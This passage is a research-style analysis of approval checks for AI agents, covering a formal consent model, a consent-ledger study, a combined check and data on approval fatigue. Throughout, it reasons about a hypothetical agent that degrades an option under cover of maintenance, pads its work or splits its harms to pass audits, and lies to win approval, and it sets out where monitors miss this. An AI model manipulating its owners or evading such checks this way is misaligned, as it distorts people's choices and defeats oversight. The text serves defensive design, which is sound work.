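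Two examples from Richens and colleagues come close to proving that causal facts can't determine which baseline to use. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The causal equations for the two cases are identical once the variables are renamed, but most people think that Alice harms Bob in the theft and not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues get both answers by holding Eve's conduct fixed in the baseline for the theft, which leaves Bob with $2, and letting it vary in the baseline for the shooting, but the equations provide no basis for treating the cases differently.

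## Checking each request and checking the accumulated change

An approval screen can judge a request by what the next step would do, as the stepwise baseline does, or by the combined effect of all the steps so far, as baselines that measure from the start do. In *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, Amornbunchornvej (2026) included both methods in one mathematical model of consent and proved that neither is simply stricter than the other.

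### Memoryless and audited consent

In the model, people can finish a project together although none of them understands all of it, as the architect, electrician and inspector of a house can. The state of the project is a point in a space, and each action moves the point some distance in some direction. Participant $j$ understands only the directions in a subspace $V_j$ and takes part only in what they understand well enough.

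The interpretability of a movement $v$ to participant $j$ is the fraction of its squared length that lies within $V_j$:

$$I_j(v) = \frac{\|P_j v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

Here $P_j v$ is the part of the movement that $j$ understands. If a movement goes 3 units in a direction that $j$ understands and 1 unit at right angles to everything $j$ understands, its interpretability is 9/10. Each participant $j$ refuses any movement whose interpretability is below their threshold $\tau_j$.

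Memoryless consent applies the threshold to the next step alone. For a step of length $\lambda$ in direction $u$, participant $j$ agrees if $I_j(u) \ge \tau_j$. Audited consent applies the threshold to the total displacement since the start, including the proposed step. Participant $j$ then agrees if $I_j(D + \lambda u) \ge \tau_j$, where $D$ is the displacement so far. Only the participants needed for a step have to agree to it, and nobody votes on the whole plan. Nothing in the model moves unless a participant moves it, so the displacement is the same whether we measure it from the starting state or from initial inaction.

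In the first of the paper's two examples, participant 1 understands only horizontal movement and participant 2 only vertical movement. Both have a threshold of 0.8. They have to move the project to a point 1 unit to the right of the start and at the same height. Participant 1 can only move it to the right along a line tilted 20° upwards, and participant 2 can only move it straight down. Participant 1 moves the project until it is 1 unit to the right, which also raises it by 0.36, and participant 2 then brings it back down.

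Under memoryless consent, both agree, because the tilted step has an interpretability of $\cos^2 20° = 0.88$ to participant 1 and the downward step has an interpretability of 1 to participant 2. Under audited consent, participant 2 refuses, because the total after the downward step is purely horizontal and participant 2 understands none of it. No other sequence works either. Participant 2 accepts a total only if it extends at least twice as far vertically as horizontally, but participant 1's moves rise only 0.36 for each unit to the right. Participant 2 can't reach the required ratio by going far below the target, because the model allows participants only steps that bring them closer to their own part of the goal.

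In the second example, the target is 1 unit to the right and 0.3 up. Participant 1 can move right alone, but moving up requires both participants. Participant 1's threshold is again 0.8, and participant 2's is 0.05. Under memoryless consent, participant 1 refuses the upward step however short it is. Under audited consent, participant 1 judges the total change, whose interpretability is $1/1.09 = 0.92$, and agrees. For participant 2, the total change has an interpretability of $0.09/1.09 = 0.08$, just above the 0.05 threshold.

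| Final step | Who has to agree | Interpretability of the step | Interpretability of the total | Threshold | Memoryless | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, down | Participant 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Second example, up | Participant 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Second example, up | Participant 2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

Memoryless consent doesn't depend on distance, so someone who accepts a direction accepts any amount of movement in it. Steps they understand can therefore add up to a position they don't. Audited consent depends on proportions within the total, so a step the person doesn't understand at all can pass if they understand enough of the total. A draft of the paper claimed that one rule contained the other, until a computer search contradicted this.

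A plan can also use memoryless consent for some steps and audited consent for others. Amornbunchornvej proves that this solves some tasks that neither rule solves alone. But the mixture is more permissive than either rule, because each step only has to satisfy one of them. A designer who suspects the agent of preparing its requests wants each request to pass both checks.

Suppose the owner understands where the records are but not A's memory settings. The agent's cut from 10 to 4 is a movement of 6 that the owner doesn't understand. Nobody asks the owner about it, because maintenance doesn't require consent. Suppose the move to B is also a movement of 6, which the owner understands completely. Memoryless consent gives this request an interpretability of 1. Audited consent gives the total movement an interpretability of $36/72 = 0.5$, so an owner with a threshold of 0.8 refuses.

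The agent can pass the audit by doing more work that the owner understands. If the understood part of the total grows from 6 to 20, the interpretability rises to $400/436 = 0.92$ and the owner agrees, although A is just as damaged. The result also depends on someone's choice of how many units of memory count as much as one move.

The model leaves out most of what makes consent difficult. Its participants are truthful, share a goal and can all see a complete record of the steps taken. They agree to whatever they understand well enough, whether or not they like it. Because the formula squares lengths, $I_j(v) = I_j(-v)$, so cutting A by 6 and improving it by 6 have the same interpretability. An owner who fully understood that a move would ruin the firm would have to agree to it. The owner's answer also doesn't depend on what happens if they refuse, so the agent can't distort that answer by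 making refusal worse. Amornbunchornvej describes the claims about real teams as plausible but untested.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows a reviewer the combined effect of earlier steps. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from raw invoice rows and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a prompt that describes only the sending gives the user no reason to refuse.

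A recorder outside the agent's control logs each action and its effects without relying on the agent's account. When the agent makes a new file from older ones, the new file inherits all their histories, so it stays linked to the raw rows. Before a consequential action, a monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restriction. Its verdict is "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". The reviewer's screen quotes the restriction, names the exact action and states the combined effect in a sentence linked to the log. It doesn't show the verdict, so the reviewer still has to judge.

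The study had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in all, and half of the requests broke the user's restriction. The full log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests only the effect of how the screen arranges those facts.

| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Violating requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
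|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | The above and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | The above, the restriction and all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | The same facts, arranged around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

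Most of the improvement came from giving people the information, and the further gain from arranging it in a ledger is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The analysis was exploratory and not registered in advance. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each screen. This is discouraging for consent, because an agent that patiently prepares a request would leave this kind of chain.

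The monitor did better than the reviewers. It flagged 107 of 120 violating requests (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Among 120 harmless requests, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The researchers then had it block every request it flagged or couldn't assess. In runs designed to end in a violation, the share with an unauthorised effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Both agents were small models, and the tests repeated 24 violating scenarios with variations, so the number of independent cases is smaller than these totals.

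The monitor caught 86% of the violations that only the history revealed when it could remember earlier events, and 20% when that memory was removed. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for a guard that adds up what an agent has disclosed. One agent had committed a certain kind of violation in 22 of 60 runs, and the guard stopped every violation of that kind without blocking any harmless runs.

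The restriction mattered almost as much. Without it, the monitor's detection of those violations fell to 37.5% and its false alerts tripled. But the restriction also limits the ledger as a test of consent. Suppose the owner of the records has given the agent only one instruction, to ask before moving them. The agent cuts A, which counts as maintenance, and then asks. It has broken no rule, so "allowed" is the correct verdict. The cut appears in the log, but the ledger doesn't link it to the move, because the records don't derive from A's memory settings.

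The ledger therefore tests whether an action complies with the user's stated terms, not whether the agent distorted the user's choice. The study didn't test distortion either. The restriction determined the right answer in each scenario, and nobody asked participants what they themselves wanted or what they would have answered before the agent's earlier steps.

### A combined check

A designer can put both checks on one screen. When the agent makes a request, the screen would show the original terms, the request's effect relative to the present state, and how far the person's fallback position has changed since the last valid reset.

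Let $v(s)$ again be the value of A in state $s$, let $v_q$ be the value of what the owner has after saying yes, and let $\tau$ be the step of the last valid reset. The effect of the request is $v_q - v(s_t)$. The accumulated change has two parts:

$$v(s_t) - v(s_\tau) = \big[v(s_t) - v(s_t^{(\tau)})\big] + \big[v(s_t^{(\tau)}) - v(s_\tau)\big]$$

The first bracket is the agent's share of the change, measured against inaction since the reset. The second is the change that would have happened anyway. A designer can measure the left-hand side directly but has to estimate how it divides between the two brackets.

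After the agent has cut a stable A to 4, the request is worth $7 - 4 = 3$ to the owner and the accumulated change is $4 - 10 = -6$. The sum is −3, so a yes would leave the owner 3 below where they were at the last reset. An honest request after A has declined to 5 also gives a total of −3, but the agent caused none of that decline.

Suppose the owner's original terms allowed maintenance but told the agent not to take A below 8 and to ask before moving the records. The check holds a request if the agent's share of the loss is more than 1 or if the agent has broken these terms.

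| What happened before the request | A now | Effect of the move now | Change in A since the reset | Agent's share | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A was stable and the agent did nothing | 10 | −3 | 0 | 0 | Kept | Passes |
| A declined by itself | 5 | +2 | −5 | 0 | Kept | Passes |
| The agent cut a stable A | 4 | +3 | −6 | −6 | Broken | Held |
| The agent cut a declining A | 4 | +3 | −6 | −1 | Broken | Held |
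| The agent cut A after maintaining it for two years | 4 | +3 | −6 | +3 | Broken | Held |
| The agent lowered a stable A within the terms | 8 | −1 | −2 | −2 | Kept | Held |
| The agent falsely said that a stable A was failing | 10 | −3 | 0 | 0 | Kept | Passes |

Each part catches cases that another misses. The agent's share catches the reduction to 8, which the terms allow but which raises the probability of a yes from 0.05 to 0.27. The terms catch the cut to a declining A and the cut after two years of dependence, where comparison with inaction shows little harm or even a benefit. They can do this only if the log records that the agent made the cut, because A's value alone doesn't show the cause. The agent can't escape the check by waiting a step or by dividing the damage into six cuts that would each pass a per-step tolerance. It also can't hide the cut by doing other useful work, because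 the check tracks A itself rather than a proportion of everything that has changed.

The owner needs to see the effect of the request, even though that effect never causes a hold. An owner who learned only that the agent had damaged A might refuse out of anger and be left with 4 when they could have had 7. If the agent can repair A, it should do so, which returns the probability of a yes to 0.05, and then ask again. If it can't, the owner can choose between 4 and 7 knowing that the agent caused the loss, but their answer shouldn't reset the baseline.

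Using the fallback instead of the probability of a yes also prevents an approved disk check from making a damaged A the new baseline. The combined check would show the loss of 6 when the agent asked for the disk check. If a reset also requires a request to pass this check, later checks will still count the damage.

The agent must not be able to change the terms. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that change after a user authorises them. When the user grants permission, the system fixes a ceiling on what the agent may do. Evidence of good performance can give the agent more freedom below the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling. The grant also lists which changes to the agent leave the grant in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent stays below the ceiling.

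Such a list would help with outdated approvals. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in how agents and people interact, describes permissions that remain available after the conditions for granting them have changed. It also reports that behaviour drifted over repeated use in 56 of 695 incidents, and notes that failures which build up over time rarely show in a single exchange. If the owner agreed to move the records because A was declining and the firm then repaired A, the agent shouldn't be able to rely on that approval a year later.

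#### What it misses and what it flags wrongly

The false claim in the last row passes the check because A hasn't changed. The screen would still show the owner that A is worth 10, contradicting the agent's claim, as long as that value is measured rather than reported by the agent. If the agent spends weeks persuading the owner to care about a feature that only B has, the screen shows nothing unusual. To detect that, the designer would have to add an estimate of distortion, which requires a model of how the owner decides. The check also lets the agent wait for A to decline naturally before asking, though the owner would see how far A had fallen.

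An authorised test that takes A offline for an hour would appear as a loss of 10 and a breach of the terms. The check would also hold a request if the owner had asked by telephone for a reduction in A and nobody had recorded it.

Mistaken forecasts cause false alarms too. If the designer expects A to be worth 7.5 under inaction but its value falls to 5 by itself, an honest agent appears to have caused a loss of 2.5, and the check holds its request.

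The opposite mistake, understating the agent's share, could be more dangerous, because an owner who sees a share of 0 may stop looking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an improved display of an agent's steps made reviewers more confident, especially when they were wrong. The ledger study acknowledges the same risk and has not yet tested whether reviewers notice an incorrect summary. The combined check should therefore show the agent's share as "unknown" when it has no good estimate of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and still show the measured change.

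#### What it costs

At the median times in the ledger study, someone who answers 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes with plain prompts and about 55 with the ledger. An automatic monitor could check every request and show the full ledger screen only for those it flagged. At the study's rate of false alerts and unknowns, it would show that screen for about 6 harmless requests in 100, and the total would be about 29 minutes. However, any violation the monitor missed would appear as a plain prompt, and participants approved 55% of the violations they saw that way.

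The number of requests matters as well as the time each one takes. People can get used to prompts and stop examining them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic consider this approval fatigue a core vulnerability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with people's files. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically.

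Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for this from the company's coding tool, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one prompt in each session described a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, because it published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, since they weren't working on their own projects. But the decline within a session is hard to explain by Anthropic's interest or the testers' lower stakes.

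The problem would be worse if violations were rare. In the ledger study, 95.5% of the monitor's alerts were correct, but half of the requests it checked were violations. If only 1 request in 100 were a violation and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1 alert in 5 would be correct. An owner who had dismissed four false alerts in a row might well dismiss a correct one.

Asking less often but at better moments may therefore work better than asking every time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of how people find and correct an agent's errors to decide when to ask for confirmation. The 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster with these checks than when they checked only at the end. The model minimises the time lost to errors, so a designer concerned with consent would need a different objective and might, for example, ask before any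 step that would lower the person's fallback position.

People may also examine a plan more carefully than a single command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its tool presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, though some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. For the records, the advantage of plan approval is that the owner answers before step 1, while A is still worth 10. The agent would have to either disclose that it intended to cut A, or omit the cut and later depart from the plan, which would be visible in the log.
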